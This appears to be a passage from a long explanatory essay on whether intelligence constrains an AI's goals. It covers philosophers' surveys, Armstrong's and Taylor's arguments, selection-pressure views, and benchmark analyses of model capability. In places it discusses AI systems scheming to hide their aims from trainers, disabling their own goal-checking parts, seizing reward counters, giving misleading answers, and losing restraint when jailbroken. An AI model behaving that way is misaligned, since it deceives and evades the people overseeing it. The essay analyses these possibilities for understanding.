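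Häggström says the top right combination requires an objectively true morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn and, having learned it, will act on. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, though he doesn't rule it out. Yudkowsky calls the view that what is right must, by definition, motivate anyone who understands it "universalist moral internalism". He thinks this view contradicts the orthogonality thesis outright. Supporters of the view could say that a paperclip maximiser doesn't truly understand rightness, even if it predicts everything people will say about it. In that case, a machine can be capable without this special kind of understanding.

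Even if the Tall Order is true, people may not be safe. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on this morality would turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is probably not human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would let the machine have almost the whole accessible universe if it left the Milky Way to us.

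People who reject moral realism sometimes treat the orthogonality thesis as an obvious consequence, but one can consistently reject both. Minds might end up with similar goals because only some goals can survive in a mind that keeps rewriting itself, perhaps because a machine can check its own retraining properly only when its goal concerns its own sensory input. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano gave this kind of convergence significant probability, though it wasn't his leading hypothesis. The surviving goals might include none that are friendly to humans. Competition could also favour some goals over others without making them any better.

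### What philosophers think

Much depends on moral realism, which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about in two large surveys of academic philosophers, the PhilPapers surveys. In 2009, 56% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 28% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. In 2020, the figures were 62% and 26%.

These figures are evidence that moral realism is neither a fringe view nor a religious holdover. They are weaker evidence that it is true, because philosophers have no agreed way of checking their answers, and people who suspect that ethics has no subject matter may be less inclined to become philosophers. About 1,800 philosophers answered in 2020, under a quarter of those invited. The question also didn't define realism, so someone who holds the fixed-standard account could reasonably have chosen that answer.

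Opinion in the surveys was much more evenly divided on moral motivation. In 2020, 41% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are connected by their nature, and 39% favoured externalism, which denies this. Multiplying 62% by 41% does not give the share of philosophers who accept the Tall Order, since some are internalists *because* they reject realism. They think that moral judgements motivate people because they express attitudes and don't report facts. And as Yudkowsky notes, modern internalists usually make a claim about people who sincerely call something right. They need not think that the same facts would move every possible mind, and the surveys had no question about whether a superintelligence would discover morality and obey it.

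## Which goals could accompany high intelligence, and which are likely

Moral facts are only one thing that might limit what an intelligent agent wants. Some goals might make intelligent thought impossible, and evolution, competition or training might favour some goals over others. To predict what real machines will want, we have to know which goals are common as well as which are possible.

### Armstrong's existence arguments

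Armstrong begins with agents that nobody could build. Any measure of progress towards a goal can serve as a reward for AIXI, which uses the same method to maximise any reward. Armstrong also imagines a computer outside the universe with unlimited computing power and a good knowledge of physics. It tells an obedient agent inside the universe which actions would best serve the agent's goal, and its advice is equally good for any goal.

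The AIXI example proves less than it seems to. AIXI maximizes its reward signal, not what the signal is supposed to measure, so an AIXI rewarded for paperclips might take over the device that counts them and make none. The outside computer avoids this because it predicts the paperclips themselves.

AIXI-like super-agents can't exist, so to extend the argument to agents that could, Armstrong supposes that a super-agent has to design a machine that will pursue its goal in the real world. The best machine it can design is then a real-world agent with that goal. The argument doesn't require the super-agent to exist, because whether a design works doesn't depend on who produced it.

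This argument assumes that there is a good design to find. If wanting paperclips somehow prevented a machine from being efficient, the super-agent would look through every design and still come back with a poor one. The thought experiment is more useful for showing what someone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to believe. For at least one goal G of manageable complexity, they must accept all of these claims:

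- No efficient real-world algorithm has goal G.
- A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to create one.
- A human society that badly wanted to create one would fail, even with a million years and great knowledge of AI.
- A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G itself would fail, and so would any alien society.
- No pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to pursue G, and no environment could make one evolve.

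Armstrong says the later claims follow from the first and merely illustrate how strong it is. He finds the claim about a human society achieving G especially hard to believe, because people will organise themselves around almost any task if someone pays or threatens them enough.

A critic could answer that people who work for a bribe want the bribe and pursue G only to get it. Armstrong responds by putting the pressure inside the agent. Someone with a gun to their head will use all their intelligence to do what the gunman orders. A single program could likewise combine a clever part that wants to survive with a simple part that measures progress towards G and threatens to erase the clever part if progress stops. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so the whole program has goal G. But the clever part has a reason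 to disable the simple part, and if it succeeded, the program would stop pursuing G.

Armstrong has a stronger argument about superhuman machines. Suppose engineers can build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. They could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI could then use the oracle's answers to choose the action that best serves G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must also think oracles are impossible. But every superintelligence needs to predict the results of its own actions, so they would have to believe that this ability works only when it serves certain goals. It is hard to see why accurate prediction would require any particular goal, although an oracle with goals of its own might give misleading answers.

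These arguments make a strong case that highly intelligent agents could have a huge range of goals, but they don't show how common each goal would be. Armstrong notes that the first advanced AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods, and that these teams will probably aim for a narrow set of goals. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

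### Where goals might settle

An agent's final goal may change as the agent becomes more capable. Häggström pictures this change as a path through the space of possible goals and asks where such paths can end. He calls these end points convergence points and, following a suggestion from Armstrong, compares views about AI by how many convergence points there would be under each.

| Number of convergence points | What this means | What designers could choose |
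|---|---|---|
| Most goals | The orthogonality thesis, as Häggström reads it | Almost any lasting goal |
| Some goals | A position between the extremes | One of the available end points |
| One goal | Full convergence, for example on moral facts that move every intelligent agent | Nothing about where the goal ends up |
| None | Goals never settle | No lasting goal |

If an AI's goals could converge on only some end points, designers would have to start it with goals that lead to the end point they want. The set of starting goals that lead to a particular end point is called its basin of attraction.

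The possibility claim can hold for a goal that isn't a convergence point. A superintelligent machine might want paperclips for a century before it came to want something else, and during that century it would be the kind of agent that the orthogonality thesis describes. The number of convergence points also doesn't determine how likely each one is, since nearly all starting points could lead to the same one. Predicting an AI's goal would require knowing what share of starting points leads to each convergence point and where training tends to start.

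Armstrong argues against two possible restrictions on the goals of superintelligences that humans design. "Incompleteness" means that none of them could have goals from certain large categories, and "convergence" means that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. Convergence would have to happen even when the designers knew about it and tried to stop it. A self-improving machine would usually try to stop it too, to protect its present goal. Armstrong finds incompleteness more plausible than convergence, because some goals might be out of reach for human designers even if agents with those goals could exist.

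He also points out that failing to give machines the goals we intend is no evidence that their goals will converge, since bugs and accidents could just as easily lead to a wider range of goals.

### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects both ends of this range. Her obliqueness thesis is that goals tend to change as intelligence rises but do not all converge on the same ones. She also denies that agents divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. The name is a geometric analogy in which orthogonal goals are at right angles to intelligence, convergent goals lie along a diagonal, and oblique goals lie at some angle in between.

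Taylor also argues that preferences become more coherent as intelligence rises. Simple agents tend to have conflicting preferences because they lack the computation to check for conflicts. Suppose an agent has circular preferences among forests, cities and paperclips, and will pay a penny for each swap to one it prefers. A trader could lead it round this circle forever, collecting three pennies each time, which economists call a money pump. A more intelligent agent would tend to notice the problem and remove it, so its preferences would come closer to fitting a utility function. Taylor concludes that strong orthogonality is false, because incoherent preferences are hard to combine with high intelligence, and perfectly coherent ones with low intelligence.

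The money-pump argument connects intelligence to the *form* of an agent's preferences, but it constrains their content very little. An agent can escape the money pump by ranking forests, cities or paperclips first, so a coherent paperclip maximiser is as safe from money pumps as a coherent philanthropist.

In Taylor's argument from ontology, intelligence does affect the content of goals. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. A more intelligent agent tends to adopt a more accurate ontology, which its old goal may no longer fit. Suppose an agent wants two distant bells to ring at the same moment, and then learns from the theory of relativity that observers in relative motion can disagree about whether distant events are simultaneous. Neither its old goal nor the new physics determines whether it should go by the clocks of someone standing on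 Earth, go by those on a passing spaceship, or decide that its wish made no sense.

A general rule might translate old goals into new terms with as little distortion as possible, but someone would have to decide how to measure distortion. Taylor thinks this choice looks more like a preference than something reason can settle, though she says she would change her mind if someone found a satisfactory rule. She also suggests that paperclips seem natural to care about only at roughly human intelligence and would look increasingly arbitrary to more intelligent minds.

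That seems too hasty for paperclips. People who learn that tables are mostly empty space still buy them. A machine that understood every atom in a paperclip could still tell paperclips from staples, and it could settle the few borderline cases with its own rule. Goals that depend on a mistaken theory are more vulnerable, and perhaps some human values are too. If a machine learned to copy and merge minds, "treat each person equally" would need a new interpretation much more urgently than "make paperclips" would.

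Taylor finds further support in logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market where programs trade on the statements and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can never be settled, and the market may end up giving these almost any probability, so the method doesn't fix a single probability for every statement. But even these probabilities move as the market makes them consistent with the rest. If some of the statements were about how good various outcomes are, their probabilities would move too, because the method doesn't exempt any kind of statement from revision.

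Engineers could instead write a fixed definition of the goal and keep it separate from the machinery that forms beliefs, as in a simple noughts and crosses program. Taylor replies that simple divisions like this tend to fail when the system has enormous computing power, because a search through huge numbers of programs may turn up one with aims of its own, which then takes control. One of her readers was confident that designers could build defences against such takeovers, but neither side has an advanced system to test.

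The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a more practical argument that goals and abilities are likely to be intertwined, because keeping them separate takes more computation. A planner that can take any goal has to learn about everything that might matter to some goal, and it has to search for a new plan each time. A network trained for one goal can leave out whatever doesn't matter to that goal and learn good responses in advance. It runs faster, but it may perform badly if it is later given a different goal. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will consist of a general-purpose engine with a replaceable goal. It doesn't rule out any particular goal, because engineers could train another network for that goal from the start.

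Nobody knows how strongly intelligence influences goals. Taylor roughly guesses that goals are 3 degrees off the diagonal, which is close to full convergence, though she admits it is unclear what the number measures. One reader suggested 60 degrees. She accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, so she argues mainly against the strong form of orthogonality. She also warns that goals that change with intelligence would not necessarily become morally better.

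### Selection for intelligence

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that goals change in a particular direction. Most writers on AI risk treat survival, resources and greater intelligence as means that are useful for almost any final goal. Land thinks that selection turns these means into the goals themselves. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, from April 2026, develops his view. It argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that seek greater intelligence and more options will tend to displace the others. It also argues that if there is a final attractor, it is "intelligence optimization itself", not human morality or paperclips.

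The argument depends on how hard it is to keep a narrow goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has to keep a stable concept of a paperclip as its understanding of the world changes. It has to keep the goal even after discovering that it was an accident of training. It also has to refuse changes to its motives that would make it more competitive, while its rivals accept them.

Using a small share of resources for something else can matter in a long competition. Suppose two machines start with equal resources, and whatever they reinvest doubles every year. One reinvests everything, and the other uses 1% of its resources each year to make paperclips and reinvests the rest. After 100 years, the paperclip maker has 37% as much as the other machine. After 1,000 years, it has less than a twenty-thousandth as much.

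A clever paperclip maximiser would therefore delay making paperclips and reinvest everything until it had no rivals left. Until then, it would behave in the same way and grow as fast as a machine that wanted intelligence for its own sake, so selection couldn't favour either. Its only remaining handicap would be the resources needed to store and protect the definition of a paperclip, which should be trivial for a machine that can run a planet.

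The essay partly anticipates this reply by arguing that selection tests whether an agent's motives survive reflection and surprises, which is harder than pursuing a useful means once. But a machine that wants intelligence faces the same test, because its definition of intelligence must also survive new discoveries. Intelligence is much harder to define than a paperclip, as the trouble with ranking agents shows. The machine might also devote too many resources to forms of intelligence that don't help it compete, whereas a paperclip maximiser would acquire only as much intelligence as was useful.

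The essay also cites human history as a sign that goals broaden as thinking improves. Evolution gave our ancestors fairly local drives, such as wanting to explore the next valley, and their descendants have mapped the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The essay concedes, however, that people have kept their sweet tooth and their interest in sex. Human history therefore shows that some drives broaden and others last, but it doesn't show which kind a machine's main goal would resemble.

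A narrow goal might not need to survive competition for long. A machine with a stupid goal could get far enough ahead to stop anyone else from competing, which would end selection between rivals. The essay calls this early lock-in "the real crux". It answers that the winner would always have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own copies. These tasks take intelligence, but the winner could do them all in order to make paperclips.

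A reader commenting on the essay offered ants as a counterexample, since they aren't very clever but are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings. AI agents that can duplicate themselves using almost no resources and copy one another's methods might do best as huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That may be right about a direct contest between ants and people, but it doesn't show that selection favours intelligence in general, and bacteria still vastly outnumber every species with a brain.

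The essay states what would count against it. For example, researchers could look for self-modifying systems that protect whatever goals they inherit, and for agents with rigid, narrow targets that routinely beat intelligence-seekers in complex environments.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes another way that competition could make goals more alike. Suppose an AI needs Alice's help and promises to reward her afterwards. Once she has helped, the AI would lose by rewarding her and gain nothing. Alice foresees this and refuses. If the AI can visibly rewrite its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, she will believe the promise and help. The change serves the AI's old goal, so a clever AI would make it.

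The effect depends on what other powerful agents the AI faces. According to Miller and colleagues, an AI with no powerful rivals has no need to impress anyone, so the orthogonality thesis applies to it in full. An AI dealing with a few powerful agents would adjust its goal somewhat. In fierce competition between equals, each AI could gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal, until all the survivors had nearly the same goal. In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip maximiser ends up with a goal that gives paperclips only a small weight.

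This argument works only if other agents can see an AI's goal, at least in part. If an AI could easily fake the change, Alice would have no reason to trust it. Miller and colleagues don't claim to refute every version of the thesis. Their examples count against the claim that nearly any goal is compatible with high intelligence in *every* environment, but not against the weaker claim that this is true in some environment.

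### Whether selection ranks goals by worth

Selection may not give goals a natural ordering, even though it doesn't require anyone to choose a standard, because which goal does best depends on the environment and the competition. Male side-blotched lizards in California, for example, come in three types. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated ones. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, so selection produces a cycle rather than a ranking. The goals of competing machines could form cycles too.

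Even if agents with one goal outcompeted all others in every environment, that wouldn't make their goal better. Where antibiotics are present, bacteria that resist them outcompete those that don't, but nobody thinks this makes the resistant bacteria more valuable. Similarly, if machines that wanted only greater intelligence displaced everyone else, calling the outcome good would require a further premise, such as that intelligence is worth having whoever has it.

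*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* comes close to offering such a premise. It suggests that value might consist in richer thought, understanding and beauty, which minds very unlike ours could produce. Someone could reasonably believe that, but selection pressure is no reason to, because machines competing to outthink one another might have no use for beauty.

### What reality corrects

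Yudkowsky thinks training pushes capability in one direction and leaves goals much freer. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he says that when a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back". The system's predictions fail, and training adjusts whatever caused the failure. There is roughly one right answer to what the world is like and how to find out about it, so the corrections tend to be consistent with one another.

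The world doesn't correct a utility function in this way. Many different utility functions are coherent, and training can't distinguish between two that produce the same behaviour in training, however different their results might be elsewhere. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that a system's skills are more likely to carry over to new situations than the goals its trainers intended. *A central AI alignment problem* calls this one of the most central technical challenges in the field.

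*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an August 2026 essay from the company Goodfire AI, describes a hypothetical model that learns from a quirk in its training data that answers to problems with logarithms almost always begin with a 2. The model later relies on this rule when calculating how a suspension bridge will behave in a storm, and gets the wrong results. Because its goal is to get the right answer, it looks for the error and learns to ignore the rule.

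Suppose flawed feedback has taught a model to value seeming nice and making people depend on it. The model may notice the second desire, but it can judge it only by its other desires. It might drop that desire, drop the desire to seem nice, or combine the two into something new, and in each case it would still calculate correctly about bridges.

The essay adds that a model can become capable even if its training is careless. If engineers meant to train a model on weather records but gave it Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it would still learn a lot. A similar mistake in feedback about values would teach it the wrong values.

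This asymmetry holds even if capability has no total order. Training can make progress through improvements that help with many tasks, such as better arithmetic, even if nobody can say whether a brilliant chemist is more capable than a brilliant general. The asymmetry is therefore better support for the orthogonality thesis than the claim that capabilities have a natural ordering and goals do not.

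The difference is still one of degree, because reality corrects only beliefs that get tested. The version of AIXI that obeys because it fears losing all future reward never finds out that the threat is empty. A person can be wrong about the distant past for a lifetime without being harmed by it. Reality also eliminates some goals, such as a strong desire to jump off cliffs. Yudkowsky's point is about the many goals that serve an agent equally well in training.

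His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people invented contraception. The essay from Goodfire AI contrasts this with adrenaline, which helps against tigers but not in a mathematics test. People try to stay calm in tests because they want good marks, but they don't try to change their desire for sex so that it leads to more children.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for relying on this analogy without offering a testable theory. The analogy is loose. Natural selection changes genes only through which organisms have surviving offspring, whereas engineers choose a network's training examples and can adjust all its internal settings after each batch. Yudkowsky expected this reply and answered that humans were the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence,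 and that critics were ignoring it in favour of cases that matter less. One case can show that a system's goals may differ from what the process that produced it was optimising for, but not how often they will. Today's language models are arguably a second case, and researchers can experiment on them.

### How training data constrain goals

Millidge argues that alignment may generalise further than capabilities, the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion. Human writing is full of judgements about what people want and approve of, so a model trained on it can learn human values early and easily. Recognising a good result is also usually easier than producing one. A model might therefore be able to identify what people would want in an unfamiliar situation before it could bring it about.

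*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models at all. They learn to continue texts by people who mostly share ordinary moral views, so they absorb those views along with the facts. The paper also claims that intelligence can't work without values, because an agent needs values to decide what to ignore. In chess, for example, 60 turns with about 30 possible moves each can play out in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways, far too many for any computer to check. The paper concludes that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh as raw material.

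An intelligent agent needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but that way needn't be moral. Chess programs narrow their search using learned estimates of how good unfinished positions are, and these estimates have nothing to do with human welfare. A paperclip maximiser could narrow its search in the same way, by learning which plans tend to lead to paperclips.

A model can also know what people value without valuing it. To continue a novel well, it has to predict both the hero's plans and the villain's. Critics of Millidge's view point to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things it was trained to refuse. A jailbroken model keeps its skills even though it has lost its trained restraint. This fits Yudkowsky's asymmetry, although a habit of refusing certain requests may be much shallower than a goal.

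*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* offers the more basic reply that feedback does constrain goals, but often towards the wrong ones. Human raters may reward a model for being agreeable when they meant to reward sincerity. A model with something like human empathy might stop in the middle of ten million calculus problems to wonder whether solving them was the best way to do good. It could then lose out to a model with a stranger goal that never got distracted. If this is right, it is misleading to say that training leaves goals open, because training would push them in a definite direction that nobody intended.

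The essay also considers a model that wants to have whatever values its trainers want it to have. Such a model could correct its goals against an outside standard, much as it can correct its arithmetic when a calculation fails. But the trainers would first have to instil that desire accurately, using the same imperfect feedback.

### Counting the possible goals

Another common argument infers how likely different kinds of goals are directly from how many possible goals of each kind there are. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. According to this argument, goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of possible goals, so a superintelligent AI will probably have some other goal.

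Such an argument needs a way to count goals, and there is no natural way to count them. If the possible outcomes are forests, cities and paperclips, a ranking chosen at random has a one in three chance of putting paperclips first. If we list steel paperclips and brass paperclips separately, the chance that one of them comes first is one in two, even though only the list has changed.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize an argument that AIs are likely to scheme, which means hiding their real aims from their trainers until they can pursue them safely. The argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed, is that schemers could have a wide variety of goals, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme must have benign ones. Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. If a network has learned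 the right answers to 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one is completely right. Yet networks often do well on questions they haven't seen, because training doesn't pick answers at random.

Defenders of counting arguments reply that networks generalise well partly because engineers worked hard to find methods that make them do so. Before those methods were found, a counting argument would have given fair warning that networks might generalise badly, and nobody has yet found equally reliable methods for shaping goals. Defenders also reply that the comparison works best when new questions resemble those in training, and the worry about AI goals concerns situations very unlike training, such as a real chance to seize power.

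Both answers depend on what training does, so the count adds little. The argument applies only if there is no strong reason to expect a good goal, and the two sides disagree about whether training provides such a reason.

Suppose a goal starts close to human values and then shifts slightly. If the goals people could live with form a thin thread through a many-dimensional space of goals, almost any shift will leave the thread. If they form a thick region, small shifts are harmless. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, but experiments have begun to show how training affects the goals of existing models. Anthropic reports that the same final training can leave two models with different values if they were trained earlier on different descriptions of how they should behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about well-behaved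 or badly behaved AI had an effect in situations similar to those in the documents, but that the effect weakened as the situations became less similar.

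## What measurements across AI models show about capability and values

Researchers have run many language models on the same tests, so they can check whether capability behaves like a single quantity and whether models' values change as it rises. We can rank most pairs of models by dominance only if models that do well on one test usually do well on the others.

AI models that score higher on one benchmark (a standard test for AI models) tend to score higher on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks ranked models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Correlations between benchmarks from different subjects, such as maths and coding, were about as strong as those between benchmarks from the same subject, with medians only 0.11 apart.

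### How a single factor comes out of a table of scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, explains this. A common modern way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis. Its first component is the weighted sum of the columns in a table of scores that varies most from row to row. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

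Suppose five models take two tests, and the table gives each score relative to the average:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Maths plus coding | Coding minus maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Q | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| T | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

The two tests have a correlation of 0.8. The first component weights them equally, so it is the fourth column rescaled, and it captures 90% of the variance. The last column captures the remaining 10%. One number per model therefore summarises the table well, but S and T tie for the highest score even though S is better at coding and T at maths.

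If *n* tests all have the same spread and every pair has correlation *r*, the first principal component captures (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variance. For ten tests, that is 10% if they are uncorrelated, 55% if *r* is 0.5 and 91% if *r* is 0.9.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied this method to nearly 80 openly available models in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024). The first component captured about 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%. Within a family of models, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Most of the models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the tests were standard ones of the time, such as school-level maths problems and common-sense questions.

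A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, covered newer and more varied benchmarks, and its first component captured only about half the variance. The benchmarks' weights on that component were all positive and fairly even. The weight was 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. This may make the scores look more one-dimensional than they are.

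Epoch compared the components with those from random tables of the same shape to see which might be real. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component had positive weights on tests where a model operates a computer or does the work of an imaginary company, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard maths. Epoch's analyst could not interpret this pattern until a colleague recognised it as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

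Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

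The two explanations have different implications for a natural ordering. In the deep world, a model with more of the underlying ability would be better at everything, whatever people wanted it for. In the contingent world, the single line partly reflects what customers have paid for, and the scores might not have lined up if customers had wanted different things.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

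Epoch also publishes a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), that compares models even if they have taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula borrowed from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs to gain about 35 points of ECI to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

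Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two numbers determine the units but don't affect the order of the models.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since matched Fable 5.2, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

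A model's score can change even though the model stays the same, because Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results arrive. Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166. Epoch has also changed its statistical method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

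The formula assumes much of what one might want to use the index to prove. Every slope is positive, so a model with a higher ECI has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If a weaker model beats a stronger one on some test, the formula treats the result as noise. A close fit is evidence that one dimension describes the scores well, but the index cannot be used to show that two models cannot be ranked against each other.

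The new statistical method gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues put it at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5, and at 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Fable 5.1. Yet when Lee calculated separate indices for particular subjects, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Someone who needed a programmer could reasonably have preferred Fable 5.1, even though it was almost certainly lower on the general scale. The 99% figure assumes that the two models can be ranked on a single scale.

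### Two leading models without a ranking

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index, are a current example of a pair that dominance leaves unranked. The testing company Artificial Analysis compared them on a range of benchmarks in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

| Benchmark | What it tests | Which model is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Reasoning in physics | Claude Fable 5.2 |
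| AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Factual knowledge | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| HLE-Diamond | Knowledge and reasoning | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carrying out scientific research tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| AA-3D | Building interactive 3D scenes | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1318 to 1271 |
| AA-Robotics v0.1 | Understanding and planning physical actions | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 79 to 75 |

Some of these leads may be luck, particularly in robotics, where the test is an early version and both models can already do most of its basic tasks. The lead in 3D also depends on the taste of the human graders. But if each model has even one reliable lead over the other, the two can't be ranked.

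Even a newer version of a model may not be better at everything than the one it replaces. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on its general index but no higher on its coding index. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model in the same series, gained two points on the general index over GPT-6.1 Sol but lost three on the coding index, and was more likely to leave important facts out of its answers to questions about code.

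The order of models can also depend on how testers run them. Fable 5.2 leads the general index at its highest effort setting, which uses the most computation, but Mowshowitz notes that one setting lower it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62. He also quotes results for ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and GPT-6.2 Sol 98.2% with software that handles memory in a way adapted to OpenAI's models. With standard software, they scored 70.3% and 54.9%, so the gap between them grew from about 2 points to about 15. Anyone ranking systems must first decide whether the supporting software and the computing budget count as part of the system.

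Ordering models by capability is still useful. Epoch AI points out that models released several years apart rank the same way on almost any benchmark. The order becomes unclear mainly among models with similar capabilities, such as the top-ranked ones.

### Why the factor depends on the tests and models

The five invented models show how the choice of models affects a correlation. Across all five, maths and coding ability have a correlation of 0.8. Across only the two best models, S and T, the correlation is −1, because the better coder is the worse mathematician. Leaving out the weaker models removes the large differences between strong and weak models, so only the differences between models of similar strength remain.

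Real benchmarks that cover models from many years will similarly agree with each other, because almost every ability improved over that time. For example, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so Epoch AI warns that it could disagree more with other tests about which model is better. A strong common factor may therefore reflect general improvement over time as much as a link between abilities.

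The result also depends on the choice of tests. Adding ten coding tests to the table would make the first component mostly a measure of coding, and S would overtake T. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies that analysed language models this way. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found one. The blog argues that a reliable answer needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling such a set for humans, and AI may need a different one.

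Selection also affects which tests are used. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention if the best models do badly on them. Developers then work on those benchmarks, which can raise scores more than ability. An index built from popular tests is much more informative about the abilities that researchers and customers care about than about abilities that nobody has thought to test.

Epoch has compared the index with ordinary work by giving models real tasks from its own office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index.

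Specialised systems fit the scale worst. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, could only play Go. If a language model writes good code but plays Go less well than AlphaGo, neither system dominates the other. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Most systems on the index are general-purpose language models that companies built for similar customers, so part of the order comes from leaving out systems that would not fit it.

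### Ranking organisms, institutions and machines

For his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked people to compare AI models with organisms, humans and institutions, a comparison that benchmarks for language models can't make. A few participants listed examples of each. A second small group sorted the items by intelligence, and a third sorted them by coherence, meaning how well one could explain an item's behaviour as the pursuit of a single goal.

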